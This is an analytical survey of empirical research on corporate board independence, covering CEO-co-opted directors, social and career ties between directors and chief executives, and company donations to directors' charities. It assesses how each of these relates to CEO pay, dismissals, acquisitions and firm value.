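A study of pay gives a more favorable picture of independent directors. Bonnie Buchanan, Shuhui Wang and Tina Yang examined pensions and deferred pay, which a chief executive may lose if the company fails and which can therefore make him more cautious. They used 6,357 annual observations of 942 US companies from 2006 to 2019, according to the University of Surrey's *Firms with independent board members are more willing to challenge risky CEO* (2026). For each company they estimated a suitable amount of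 such pay from its size, debt, growth opportunities and risk, and from the chief executive's characteristics. They then measured how quickly actual pay moved toward it. In a simple version of this kind of model,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t = \lambda\,(D^*-D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the current amount, $D^*$ is the estimated target and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gap that the board closes in a year. If the chief executive has $4 million too little deferred pay, a board with $\lambda = 0.25$ closes $1 million of the gap in the first year and one with $\lambda = 0.5$ closes $2 million.

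Boards with a larger share of independent directors closed the gap faster. The difference was greatest at companies that had high growth opportunities, could easily raise money or had overconfident chief executives. Independent boards moved more slowly when the wrong pay posed less risk, which suggests they were using some judgement. Independence mattered more than pressure from institutional investors or large shareholders.

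This evidence concerns something directors do, so it is closer to monitoring than a correlation with profits is. But the target is an estimate, and directors may never have had one in mind. A board that follows pay consultants' advice could move quickly toward the industry norm without challenging the chief executive.

### Three readings of a weak correlation

Board independence is only weakly related to firm performance, but it seems to go with different behavior in studies of dismissals, takeovers, deferred pay and misconduct. Those studies don't fit the simplest explanation for the weak relation, which is that independent directors do nothing useful. They are correlational too, and some of their results may come from the kinds of companies that choose independent boards. Still, it would be odd for selection to produce an apparent benefit in so many specific decisions and almost none in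 overall performance.

Another explanation could be that each company already has the board it needs. If every patient takes the right dose of a medicine, patients on high doses won't be healthier than patients on low ones, even though the medicine works. Similarly, a company with complicated technology might need more insiders, and one with a domineering founder might need more outsiders. If both choose well, independence won't correlate with performance. This would also explain why governance data add nothing to the machine-learning predictions. But it assumes that the people who choose directors want what is best for the company, and Bebchuk and Fried argue that the chief executive has too much influence over that choice. Faleye's results also count against this explanation, because they imply that many companies chose a board that made them less profitable. A rule that forces companies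 to change their boards is a better test, since it should hurt those that had chosen well.

The last possibility is that independence matters but the ratio measures it badly. Suppose directors' actual independence correlates at 0.10 with performance and at only 0.25 with the share of directors who pass a formal test. If the errors in the formal measure are unrelated to performance, the observed correlation will be 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, about what Dalton and colleagues found. Meta-analysts correct for measurement error, but Solarino and Boyd's correction, which assumes a reliability of 0.8, raises a correlation by only a quarter. That may be enough if researchers sometimes misclassify directors at random, but it is far too little if a director can pass the test and still be loyal to the chief executive.

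Some companies met the rules after Sarbanes-Oxley without changing their directors, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes. The new definition let them reclassify people from non-independent to independent, which raised their share of independent directors without changing the relationships in the boardroom. Researchers can check how much such misclassification matters by sorting the same directors by their outside ties to the chief executive, as Fracassi and Tate did, or by whether they joined the board during the chief executive's tenure.

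## Directors appointed under the sitting chief executive

A director can pass every independence test and still owe the seat to the chief executive. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) looked for signs of this at S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. They called directors co-opted if they had joined the board after the current chief executive took office.

The reasoning is that directors already on the board hired the chief executive, while those who joined later probably needed at least his approval. Coles and colleagues offer the measure as a proxy for directors' dislike of monitoring in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model. The measure is crude because it uses only dates, but they are public and hard to dispute.

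One could also argue for the opposite prediction, because directors who picked the chief executive may not want to admit a mistake that later appointees had no part in.

### Co-option and non-co-opted independence

Co-option is the number of co-opted directors divided by board size, whether or not those directors are formally independent. Non-co-opted independence is the share of the board made up of independent directors who were there before the chief executive. Coles and colleagues also used a tenure-weighted form of co-option, on the theory that directors gain influence the longer they serve:

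$$\text{Tenure-weighted co-option} = \frac{\sum_i T_i D_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of years director $i$ has been on the board, and $D_i$ is 1 if the director is co-opted and 0 if not.

Suppose a board has ten directors, seven of them independent. Five directors joined after the chief executive, and four of those five are independent. The independence ratio is 0.7 and co-option is 0.5. Only three independent directors joined before the chief executive, so non-co-opted independence is 0.3. Suppose also that the five co-opted directors have served one, two, three, four and five years, a total of 15, and the other five have served seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven years, a total of 45. Tenure-weighted co-option is then 15/60, or 0.25.

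The example is close to a typical board in the sample:

| Measure | Ten-seat example | Average in Coles and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence ratio | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Co-option | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Tenure-weighted co-option | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Co-opted directors who are independent | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Non-co-opted independence | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On the average board, more than two-thirds of directors were formally independent, but only about a third were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office.

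If one of the three long-standing independent directors retires and another independent director takes the seat, the independence ratio stays at 0.7, but co-option rises to 0.6 and non-co-opted independence falls to 0.2. In the data, co-option rose steadily with the chief executive's tenure, while the independence ratio stayed at around 69%. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.07).

### Dismissals

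To test whether co-opted boards are slower to dismiss a failing chief executive, Coles and colleagues estimated

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha_0+\alpha_1(C\times R)+\alpha_2R+\alpha_3C+\alpha_4I+\dots$$

$P$ is the chance of a forced departure in a given year, $C$ is co-option, $I$ is the independence ratio, and $R$ is the company's share return over the past year minus the market's. The remaining terms adjust for the chief executive's tenure and shareholding, whether he also chairs the board, and several other features of the company and its board. They include firm fixed effects, a separate constant for each company, so the regression compares each company with itself over time. The researchers matched each departure to the directors in office when it happened. If a chief executive left in February and the annual meeting was in March, they used the board that shareholders had elected the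 year before.

They estimated $\alpha_2$ at −2.153 and $\alpha_1$ at 2.021, so the effect of returns on the log odds of dismissal is $-2.153+2.021C$, where $C$ is the co-opted share of the board. Poor returns therefore raise the odds of dismissal substantially when no directors are co-opted, but hardly at all when the whole board is, because the effect shrinks from −2.153 to −0.132.

The paper also gives the result as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in the chance of a forced departure for each percentage point of return. At average co-option the elasticity is −1.331, so a ten-point drop in returns raises the chance by about 13%, for example from 2.5% a year (the rate in the full sample) to 2.8%. When co-option is one standard deviation higher, or about three more seats on a ten-person board, the elasticity is −0.476, and the same ten-point drop raises the chance by only about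 5%.

When the researchers tested the independence ratio in the same way, it had no significant effect on how dismissals responded to returns. Its coefficient was 0.295 with a z-statistic of 0.3, and significance normally requires about 2.

### Pay and investment

Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay, or about $345,000 a year at the sample average of $4.9 million. Estimated pay was about 22% higher with a fully co-opted board than with a board that had no co-opted directors.

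Chief executives' higher pay under co-opted boards didn't seem to come with stronger incentives. Stronger incentives might have made the higher pay fair, because someone whose wealth depends heavily on the share price will want compensation for that risk. One standard deviation more co-option went with a 12% lower pay-performance sensitivity, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual thresholds for significance.

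The investment result is weaker. Capital spending averaged 5.2% of assets, and one standard deviation more co-option went with an increase of about 3% of that figure, or less than 0.2% of assets. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of comparing each company with itself. Even if the effect is real, it could be good or bad for shareholders, because a chief executive who controls his board might build an empire or might make good investments that the board would otherwise have blocked. Coles and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these. They cite Pan and colleagues, who found that investors react worse to a chief executive's acquisitions as his control of the board grows, which is some evidence for empire-building.

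### Co-opted independent directors

These results might only show that chief executives bring their subordinates onto the board, since insiders can be co-opted too. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with co-opted directors who were formally independent. Where these directors made up a larger share of the board, dismissals responded less to returns, the chief executive's pay was higher and less sensitive to performance, and the company invested more. The results for co-opted insiders were similar for dismissals and investment, but showed no significant relation with pay.

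The share of independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office had the opposite relation with all four outcomes. Boards with more of these directors were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after poor returns, and they paid him less. Coles and colleagues conclude that these directors are the effective monitors.

This is nearly the same finding as the first. The shares of the two kinds of independent director add up to the independence ratio, which hardly changes over a chief executive's term, so when one share rises the other has to fall. The coefficients are therefore close in size and opposite in sign, at 0.262 and −0.210 for pay, and 3.138 and −2.899 for the response of dismissals to returns. The tests do establish that the difference exists among directors with the same formal status, which is a problem for the independence ratio because it counts them all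 equally.

### The 2002 exchange rules

To deal with endogeneity, Coles and colleagues used the 2002 exchange rules as a natural experiment. The rules required a majority of independent directors, and companies without one added new independent directors, all of whom were co-opted by definition.

Suppose a nine-person board has four independent directors, two of whom predate the chief executive. Three of the nine members are co-opted, meaning they were appointed after the chief executive took office. To meet the stock exchanges' requirement for an independent majority, the board adds two independent directors. Independent directors rise from 44% to 55% of the board, but co-opted directors also rise, from 33% to 45%, and independent directors who predate the chief executive fall from 22% to 18%. The number of co-opted independent directors doubled at companies that lacked an independent majority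 when the reforms arrived, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025).

The reforms changed much else at the same time, such as who could sit on pay committees, so a simple comparison of companies before and after 2002 wouldn't isolate co-option. The researchers instead calculated

$$\text{effect} = s_{\text{forced, after}}-(s_{\text{compliant, after}}-s_{\text{compliant, before}})$$

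where each $s$ is the strength of the relation between co-option and an outcome such as pay. The first term covers companies that had to add directors. The bracket is the change at companies that already complied, and subtracting it is supposed to remove the other effects of the reforms.

Coles and colleagues estimated a clearly significant coefficient of 0.84 for pay, compared with 0.23 in the ordinary regression. Their coefficient for the response of dismissals to returns was 8.92, compared with 2.00, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for investment had the same sign as before and was not significant.

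The signs agree for dismissals and pay, which is reassuring, but the sizes are hard to believe. A coefficient of 0.84 means that going from no co-option to full co-option would more than double a chief executive's pay. The method also assumes that the rules caused the differences in co-option at the forced companies after 2002. But the period runs to 2010, and over those years co-option also changed for ordinary reasons, such as chief executives leaving and directors retiring. The test therefore supports the main results but doesn't establish cause.

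### Co-option or time in office?

One weakness of the dismissal result is that Coles and colleagues counted a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. This includes a 52-year-old who leaves for a better job and excludes a 61-year-old forced out by the board. Random errors would tend to hide an effect. But chief executives tend to leave for better jobs after good results, and if such departures are more common among established chief executives with co-opted boards, they would make those boards look less responsive to poor performance than they are.

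The main dismissal regression also uses only 2,152 of nearly 19,000 annual observations, because it compares each company with itself and so drops those that never had a forced departure. The small sample is less of a worry because the researchers got very similar results from a larger one when they used industry effects instead.

A more serious problem is that co-option rises with tenure, and the bargaining model already predicts that a bad year is less of a threat to a long-serving chief executive. To separate the two, Coles and colleagues predicted each board's co-option from the chief executive's years in office and used only the remainder, which they call residual co-option. If boards typically reach 0.45 after six years and one board is at 0.60, its residual co-option is 0.15.

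With this measure, co-option still made dismissals less responsive to returns, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers also let other features of governance affect that responsiveness, the effect of co-option was no longer significant ($p = 0.195$), although the tenure-weighted version remained so. When they used the chief executive's tenure instead of co-option, it weakened the response in much the same way. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the effect on dismissals is due to who sits on the board and how much to how long the chief executive has been there.

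The pay result does better. Tenure alone had no effect on pay, so it can't be what makes co-option look important. (The residual measure also gives almost the same pay estimate as before, 0.227 instead of 0.223, but this isn't much of a test. The pay regression already adjusted for tenure, so removing tenure from co-option first was bound to change very little.)

Coles and colleagues also considered whether co-opted directors are slow to react to poor performance simply because they are inexperienced. Adjusting for directors' average tenure made little difference to the results.

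The oddest number in the dismissal regression is the coefficient on co-option itself, $\alpha_3$, which is 3.817. The paper reports it but doesn't discuss it. The total effect of co-option on the log odds of a forced departure is $3.817+2.021R$, which is negative only if the company trails the market by more than 189 percentage points. That would almost never happen, because a share can't lose more than 100%. Taken literally, the regression implies that chief executives with more co-opted boards are more likely to lose their jobs at any realistic level of performance. When returns match the market's, one standard deviation more co-option multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

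Loyal directors are unlikely to fire chief executives more often, so timing is a more likely explanation for the association between co-option and departures. Co-option is lowest when a chief executive arrives and rises until he leaves, so it tends to be high in the year of his departure. It then drops, because few or no directors have joined under his successor. A regression that compares a company with itself over time will therefore show an association between departures and high co-option even if co-option has no effect on departures. Adjusting for tenure should help, but the adjustment assumes that the log odds of departure change by the same amount with each year in office, which may not be true.

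This matters for the main result because an elasticity measures proportional change. If the chance of dismissal starts at 2.5%, a ten-point fall in returns adds 13% of that, or about 0.33 percentage points. If co-option is one standard deviation higher, the estimated starting chance is about 8%, and the same fall adds 5% of that, or about 0.38 points. The more co-opted board is therefore no less responsive when measured in percentage points. If the higher starting chance is only a product of timing, the proportional comparison is the right one and the finding holds. That is probably the better reading, but because the finding depends on it, the finding is less secure than its z-statistic of 3.4 suggests.

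### Who recommends new directors

A director who joined after the chief executive wasn't necessarily chosen by him. A critic whom an activist shareholder forces onto the board over his objections still counts as co-opted. The chief executive's formal role in nominations also shrank sharply during the sample period. In 1998, 54% of companies either had the chief executive on the nominating committee or had no such committee. By 2010, after the stock exchanges had required fully independent committees, the figure was 1.9%.

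Since 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, collected these disclosures for directors who joined US-listed companies between 2010 and 2019. Search firms recommended 42% of the new directors, sitting independent directors 29%, and chief executives or other executives 20%. Most of the rest joined through agreements with shareholders or through mergers and similar transactions.

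At these rates, executives recommended about one in four of the independent directors who joined under the current chief executive. Co-option therefore doesn't measure how many directors the chief executive picked. If it still predicts how boards behave, either those few directors have a large effect or something other than the recommendation makes directors who join after the chief executive more lenient.

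The 20% figure is probably too low. Companies disclosed the source for only 5,590 of 20,746 new directors, and 59% never disclosed it. They face no real penalty for this, and the SEC sent only about a dozen letters about it in ten years. Small companies were the most likely never to comply, which may be an oversight. But companies that disclosed some sources and not others were more likely to omit the source when the new director had a direct link to the chief executive. Ferri and colleagues think this is because investors would be suspicious of directors the chief executive had recommended.

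A search firm's recommendation doesn't rule out the chief executive's influence. About 26% of the directors whom search firms recommended had a direct link to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases the link was to the chief executive. Directors linked to the chief executive therefore made up about 18% of search-firm recommendations, not far below the 25% for candidates whom executives recommended and the 21% for those whom independent directors recommended. A chief executive can also influence the choice without proposing anyone, by telling the search firm what he wants or by objecting to a name.

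Directors recommended by executives later faced more opposition from shareholders. Ferri and colleagues counted the directors who had more than 20% of shareholders' votes cast against them at least once when they came up for re-election. This happened to 20% of directors recommended by executives, 14% of those recommended by independent directors and 8% of those recommended by search firms. Shareholders tend to vote against directors who side with management on matters that shareholders oppose, so the pattern suggests that the executives' candidates were friendlier to management.

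To test whether executives simply recommend people who already behaved this way, the researchers looked at votes on the same directors at other companies where they had served earlier. They found virtually no difference between the three groups. The way a director joins a board therefore seems to affect how she behaves there, which fits the idea behind co-option. But the test works only for people who had been directors before, and 49% of the executives' candidates had not.

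Votes are also an indirect measure of monitoring. Executives made more of the recommendations at smaller companies and at those where the chief executive also chaired the board, and shareholders there may have had other reasons to be unhappy. After adjusting for company characteristics, Ferri and colleagues still found less dissent against search-firm directors than against the other two groups, but they don't claim the same for the gap between executives' and independent directors' candidates. Because so many companies ignored the disclosure rule, the researchers couldn't work out how much of each board the chief executive had recommended, which a direct test of co-option would need. They don't claim that the source of a recommendation causes the differences they found.

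### Audit committees and clawbacks

Other researchers have since used co-option to study decisions in which the chief executive has a personal interest. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cassell, Myers and colleagues, 2018) measures the share of audit committee members who joined the board after the chief executive's appointment. This measure can still distinguish between audit committees now that every member must be formally independent.

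Researchers found that companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when more of the audit committee's members had been appointed under the sitting chief executive. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that ordinary business doesn't explain and that often indicate manipulation. The problem was smaller when the committee's chair had accounting expertise. An expert can probably spot a doubtful figure without relying on management's explanation, so expertise may partly make up for a lack of independence from the chief executive.

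Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not clawing the hand that feeds you*, studied clawbacks, which let a company take back executives' pay, typically after it has had to correct its accounts. A director has little to lose by agreeing to a clawback, except that the chief executive may resent it. Using 2,900 annual observations of US companies from 2007 to 2013, they found that boards with more co-opted directors were less likely to have adopted a clawback. The relation was stronger when at least one co-opted director sat on the pay committee, and at companies that had already restated their accounts, where a clawback was more likely to cost an executive money.

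We would expect both patterns if directors were protecting the chief executive, and they are harder to explain by general differences between companies. But the sample includes only companies that adopted a clawback during the period, so the study shows only how long boards delayed adoption. The stakes may also have been low. Huang and colleagues cite research on 242 companies that restated their accounts after adopting a clawback, only three of which recovered any pay.

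### Takeover defenses and social responsibility

Chief executives often lose their jobs after a takeover, so they have a reason to want defenses against one. Mohammad Dulal Miah, Rashedul Hasan and Sabur Mollah studied 5,585 annual observations of US companies from 2012 to 2022 and found that companies with more co-opted boards had more of these defenses. According to their summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the relation held for both independent and non-independent co-opted directors, and it was stronger where executives' pay was above the industry average.

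The size of the effect is unclear because the summary gives two figures that are difficult to reconcile. In the first, companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more takeover defenses, which is trivial. In the second, a 1% increase in the co-option ratio went with a 1.4% increase in an index of defenses, which would be large. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a chief executive whose company is protected from takeover stays longer, and more directors join during that time.

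*Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) reports that US companies with more co-opted boards performed worse on social responsibility, especially on environmental initiatives and diversity programs. The relation was stronger where the chief executive was powerful and where his pay rewarded short-term results. Companies with more independent directors appointed before he took office performed better. These findings extend the pattern to matters that largely benefit people other than shareholders, but a company can improve its record on initiatives and programs without doing much less harm. Other researchers have compared co-option with workplace and environmental violations, which is a more direct test.

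### More patents on co-opted boards

Nguyen, Vu and Yin (2021), in *The bright side of co-opted boards*, found that companies with co-opted boards produced more innovation, which suggests that co-option does not only weaken boards. In a sample of 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009, one additional co-opted director at a typical company was associated with 0.19 more patents a year and 0.18 more citations to its patents, after adjustment. Co-opted directors who were formally independent accounted for most of this. The estimate for these directors held up across methods, but the estimate for all co-opted directors was fairly weak and changed with the method.

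Like Coles and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found that dismissals and pay responded less to performance when co-opted independent directors made up more of the board, but they interpret this differently. Research projects often fail, and a chief executive who expects to lose his job after a failure will avoid them. Directors who tolerate early failure may therefore lead him to pursue more research. This resembles Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards, except that the benefit comes from job security rather than information sharing.

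More patents don't necessarily mean more profit, and some of the extra research may have been wasteful. But Coles and colleagues also saw hints of a benefit. In preliminary results that they didn't publish in detail, Tobin's Q rose with co-option at companies with signs that the chief executive's specialized knowledge matters, such as heavy research spending and high company-specific risk.

Both papers found that boards with more co-opted independent directors respond less to poor results, so they disagree mainly about whether shareholders should mind. A weaker response may help a company whose main danger is excessive caution. It is harder to see how it would help an audit committee, whose job is to find errors that the chief executive may prefer to leave alone.

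## Friendships, shared careers and donations between directors and executives

The co-option measure uses only dates, so a director who has known the chief executive for thirty years counts the same as a stranger who joined the board in the same month. A friend who was already on the board when the chief executive took over doesn't count as co-opted. Other researchers have therefore searched directors' biographies for links to the chief executive that independence tests ignore.

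### Shared backgrounds at the largest companies

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied 93 of the largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They called a director socially dependent if he or she had at least two of these links to the chief executive:

- both served in the military
- both graduated from the same university and were born no more than three years apart
- both were born in the same region of the US, or in the same foreign country
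- both studied the same academic subject
- both had their main job in the same industry
- both had close links of this kind to the same third person on the board

The idea comes from sociology. People with similar backgrounds tend to meet more often and get on more easily, so a director may judge a chief executive with a similar background more kindly.

Under the conventional definition, which excludes people with financial or family ties, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. That fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also excluded socially dependent directors. The average share of directors who counted as independent fell less, from about 70% to 58%, so the social criteria disqualified roughly one in six conventionally independent directors. But a board of eleven with seven independent directors loses its majority if two of them are disqualified, which partly explains why the share of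 boards fell so much. At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors were conventionally independent and only five passed both tests. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

After adjusting for company size, performance and many features of governance, chief executives earned about $3.3 million a year less where a majority of the board was both conventionally and socially independent. Average pay was $12.8 million. A conventionally independent majority made no detectable difference to pay. Among boards that had one, those without a majority that was also socially independent paid $4.1 million more than the rest.

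Chief executives' pay also responded less to performance when the board passed only the conventional test. When shareholders lost 20%, the chief executive's total pay fell by about 8% under these boards, compared with about 18% under boards that passed both tests. The difference was not quite significant at the 5% level.

The evidence on dismissals is weaker. Chief executives were 3.7 percentage points less likely to leave in a given year if their board failed the social test ($p = 0.09$), but that could just mean that people stay longer in jobs where they like their colleagues. A better measure of monitoring is turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of departure rises when performance falls. A one-standard-deviation fall in returns raised that chance by 3.2 percentage points less at firms whose boards failed the test. Hwang and Kim list this result among their main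 findings, but the $p$-value was 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance.

The researchers calculated how much extra chief executive pay went with social dependence and compared it with later profits. One standard deviation more of this extra pay went with a return on assets 0.4 percentage points lower in the following year. This estimate is only borderline significant, though it is firmer over three years. It counts against the explanation that complicated companies have high pay and friendly boards because they need a talented chief executive and a lot of advice. If the extra pay had bought better management, profits should not have been lower.

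The chief executive may have chosen some of these directors. Across 81 appointments of new chief executives, the socially dependent share of the board fell from 27.2% to 25.0% when the new chief executive arrived, then rose to 28.4% by the third year, an increase of less than half a seat on a board of twelve.

### Four kinds of tie

Under Hwang and Kim's definition, two business graduates from the Midwest count as linked even if they have never met. Fracassi and Tate mostly looked for signs that the director and the chief executive had been in the same organization. They used biographies of 20,189 directors at 2,083 S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007, and recorded four kinds of tie:

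| Tie | What counts | Share of directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current employment | Both now serve at another company, usually on its board | 1.3% |
| Past employment | Both once served at the same other company | 9.2% |
| Education | Same school, graduating within a year of each other | 0.5% |
| Other activities | Both have an active role in the same club, charity or similar organization | 7.4% |

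They added these up into a Social Network Index:

$$SNI = CE + PE + Ed + OA$$

Each term is 1 if the director has that kind of tie and 0 if not. A director scores 2, for example, if they used to work with the chief executive elsewhere and now help him run a local branch of the Boy Scouts. About 16% of directors scored at least 1, and the researchers called them "connected".

A director can have a tie to the chief executive without having been chosen for it. In 2001, 56% of Citigroup's directors had a tie to its chief executive, Sandy Weill, compared with an average of 15% across the sample. Several of these ties came from past employment at Travelers, which had since merged with Citi.

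To test whether chief executives seek out directors with ties to them, Fracassi and Tate examined 4,562 newly appointed outside directors. They measured the chief executive's power with an index of six provisions that protect managers from shareholders. When this index was one standard deviation higher, new directors had on average 18% more ties to the chief executive. The relation was weaker when they measured power by whether he was also chairman and president ($p = 0.08$) or by his tenure ($p = 0.19$).

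The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only ties through clubs, charities and similar activities. A chief executive would have less chance to see how someone handles a business decision there than at work, so it is less convincing that the pattern arises because he recommends people he knows are good. People do learn something about each other by running a charity together, though. Power and the other variables in the regression explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in new directors' ties.

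### Counting connected directors as insiders

Many studies have found no relation between board independence and company value. Fracassi and Tate tested whether this was because connected directors had been counted as independent. They related the logarithm of Tobin's Q to the number of independent directors, adjusting for board size, company size, debt, shareholder rights and the year. Each additional independent director was associated with about 0.75% higher value, which was not statistically significant ($t = 1.60$). When they counted connected directors as insiders, the figure rose to about 1.1% and became significant ($t = 3.04$). They got similar results with the percentage of independent directors.

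The result people tend to remember is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are less than one standard error apart. They differ mainly in which side of the significance threshold they fall on. A more direct test included the connected share of independent directors as a separate variable. If all of a company's independent directors were connected, its estimated value was about 10% lower than if none were ($t = 3.14$). This is still a correlation, since a badly run company might have both a low value and a board full of the chief executive's acquaintances.

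### Deaths and retirements

To deal with endogeneity, the researchers studied what happened when independent directors died or retired. They counted a departure as a retirement only if the director had reached the company's mandatory retirement age, because younger directors may leave over a disagreement or to escape a failing company. They excluded deaths and retirements of chief executives, which disrupt a company in many other ways.

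There were 151 departures of connected directors and 816 of unconnected ones. Losing any director might affect a company, so the researchers compared the two groups:

$$\text{effect} = (Q_{\text{after}}-Q_{\text{before}})_{\text{connected}}-(Q_{\text{after}}-Q_{\text{before}})_{\text{unconnected}}$$

The logarithm of Tobin's Q, a measure of company value, rose by 0.104 from two years before a connected director left to two years after, and by 0.033 when the director was unconnected. The difference of 0.070 means that value rose about 7% more when a connected director left, and it is significant at the 10% level. Adjusted for company size, debt and governance, the estimated differences over this and two other time windows were between 0.064 and 0.073.

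The test also bears on whether companies choose connected directors for their skill. If they do, and the skill outweighs any loss of monitoring, a company should lose value when such a director leaves, but the companies in the test gained value.

Retirements are a less clean natural experiment than deaths, because companies sometimes let directors stay past the retirement age. A director might stay to help a friend through a bad period and leave once the company had recovered. The retirement would then come just before better results without causing them. Fracassi and Tate answer that if connected directors were especially useful in a crisis, one would expect companies to appoint more of them when results were poor, and companies didn't. They also found no sign that performance affected the timing of unconnected directors' retirements.

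Studying directors' deaths avoids the problem, but only 17 of the directors who died were connected. Value rose by 0.077 after those deaths and by 0.020 after the deaths of unconnected directors. The difference of 0.057 is close to the main estimate but not statistically significant ($p = 0.125$).

Readers should also be cautious about the size of the effect, which is less believable than its direction. The median company in the sample had assets with a market value of about $3.7 billion, so 7% is roughly $260 million, which is a lot to gain from the departure of one director out of nine.

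The gain was larger at companies with weak shareholder rights (0.099) than at those with strong ones (0.039), but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it may be because shareholders who can easily remove directors or accept a takeover depend less on the board.

### More bids and worse ones

Fracassi and Tate compared each company with itself over time. They found that a company's odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 1.15 times as high when the connected share of its independent directors was one standard deviation higher.

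More acquisitions could be good for shareholders, so the researchers also examined the buyers' share prices around 601 large bids. Over three days, after adjusting for market movements, share prices fell 0.81% for buyers with an above-median proportion of connected directors and rose 0.15% for the other buyers. The difference of about one percentage point was significant at the 10% level. Again, the losses were mainly at companies with weak shareholder rights, where highly connected buyers' share prices fell 1.3%.

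The average bid by a high-connection company cost its shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than the average bid by other companies. Very large companies must account for much of this. If every high-connection buyer had lost 0.81% of its market value, an average loss of $473 million would require an average market value of about $58 billion, far above that of a typical S&P 1500 company.

Fracassi and Tate estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in ties lowers the value of a median company by $499 million. This is about the same as the average loss on a bid, so they suggest that one additional bad acquisition could explain the whole effect. But very large companies dominate that average. For the median company, a loss of 0.81% is at most $30 million, so it would take about 17 such bids to lose $499 million. Either connected boards reduce value in many other ways or the estimate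 for company value is too high.

Companies kept appointing directors with these ties to executives at about the same rate after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the exchange rules that followed it.

It is still unclear why connected directors might monitor less. They may see that a proposal is bad but keep quiet to protect a friendship or a future job. They may also trust the chief executive and look less hard for problems, and a director who is too trusting can sincerely believe that he or she is independent. A director makes an inquiry when $pV > c + k$. The first explanation implies a higher $k$, which is what the director loses by acting against the chief executive. The second implies that the director has a lower estimate of $p$, the chance that there is anything to find.

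Fracassi and Tate also cite *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, a 2008 working paper by Bang Nguyen-Dang on elite networks in France, as evidence that ties distort decisions about whether to keep a chief executive. The paper usefully supports Hwang and Kim's inconclusive result on dismissals because it covers a different country and a different kind of network. But an elite network may also protect a chief executive in ways unrelated to his own board, such as through contacts in government.

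### What biographies leave out

Measures of friendship based on shared schools or employers contain a lot of error in both directions. They can count two former colleagues who dislike each other as friends, and they can miss a director's closest friend, who may be a neighbor who appears in no database.

The two main studies report very different rates of school ties between directors and chief executives. About half of the directors Hwang and Kim classed as socially dependent had attended the chief executive's university, and this group made up about 14% of all directors in their sample. Fracassi and Tate found an education tie for only 0.5%. The studies' different companies and age rules must explain some of the gap, but it is too large to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

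Both studies also rely on incomplete biographies. Hwang and Kim knew the academic subject of 58% of directors and the birthplace of 67%. Fracassi and Tate had educational information for 82%, and about a quarter of their directors had no recorded activities outside business. The recorded activities often lacked dates, so Fracassi and Tate counted two people as connected through a club or charity without checking that their memberships overlapped in time.

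Both pairs of researchers treated directors with missing information as unconnected. This puts some of the chief executive's friends in the comparison group, which would normally make the effect of ties look smaller than it is. Hwang and Kim checked whether missing data could have produced their result on pay, and found that the relation between independence and lower pay was stronger for directors with fuller biographies, as one would expect if the ties were real.

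A tie can also reflect expertise. A director who has worked in the chief executive's industry knows that industry, and one who serves a medical charity may be a doctor. Fracassi and Tate's main results held when they adjusted for whether directors were doctors, lawyers, accountants or financial experts, and when they ignored ties through clubs and charities.

### Donations to directors' charities

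Company donations are easier to identify than friendships because there is a record of who paid whom. If a company gives money to a charity that one of its independent directors helps to run, the gift helps the director even though they don't receive the money, because charities usually expect their board members to raise funds. Executives influence where the company's money goes, so the director has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

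Cai, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Paying by Donating*, found that chief executives' pay was on average 9.4% higher at companies that gave to their directors' charities. An earlier draft, *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (2016), describes the data, which cover S&P 500 companies from 2003 to 2012. These gifts averaged about $500,000 per director, while directors' own pay averaged about $200,000. Under the NYSE's test, a director whose charities receive $500,000 from the company is still formally independent.

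Generous companies might simply be generous to everyone, including their chief executives. Cai and colleagues have several answers to this:

- Gifts to charities with no link to an independent director had no relation to pay.
- Pay was higher only when the money went to charities linked to members of the pay committee, particularly its chair or several members at once.
- Some directors sat on two S&P 500 boards, only one of which gave to their charities. The chief executive's pay was higher at the company that gave.
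- Pay rose by $1.2 million more in years when a company started making such gifts than in other years, and by $1.2 million less when it stopped making them.

The second and third results are hard to explain by a company's general generosity. The timing also suggests that the gifts were connected to the board seat, since companies tended to start giving to a director's charities the year after the director joined and to stop the year after the director retired.

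None of this shows that anyone made a deal. A director might not object to a pay package out of gratitude, or the same chief executives might be good at both winning people over and negotiating their pay. The relation with pay did remain after the researchers adjusted for gifts to the chief executive's own charities. *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy* (Masulis and Reza, 2015) concluded more directly that chief executives use company donations to strengthen their ties with independent directors.

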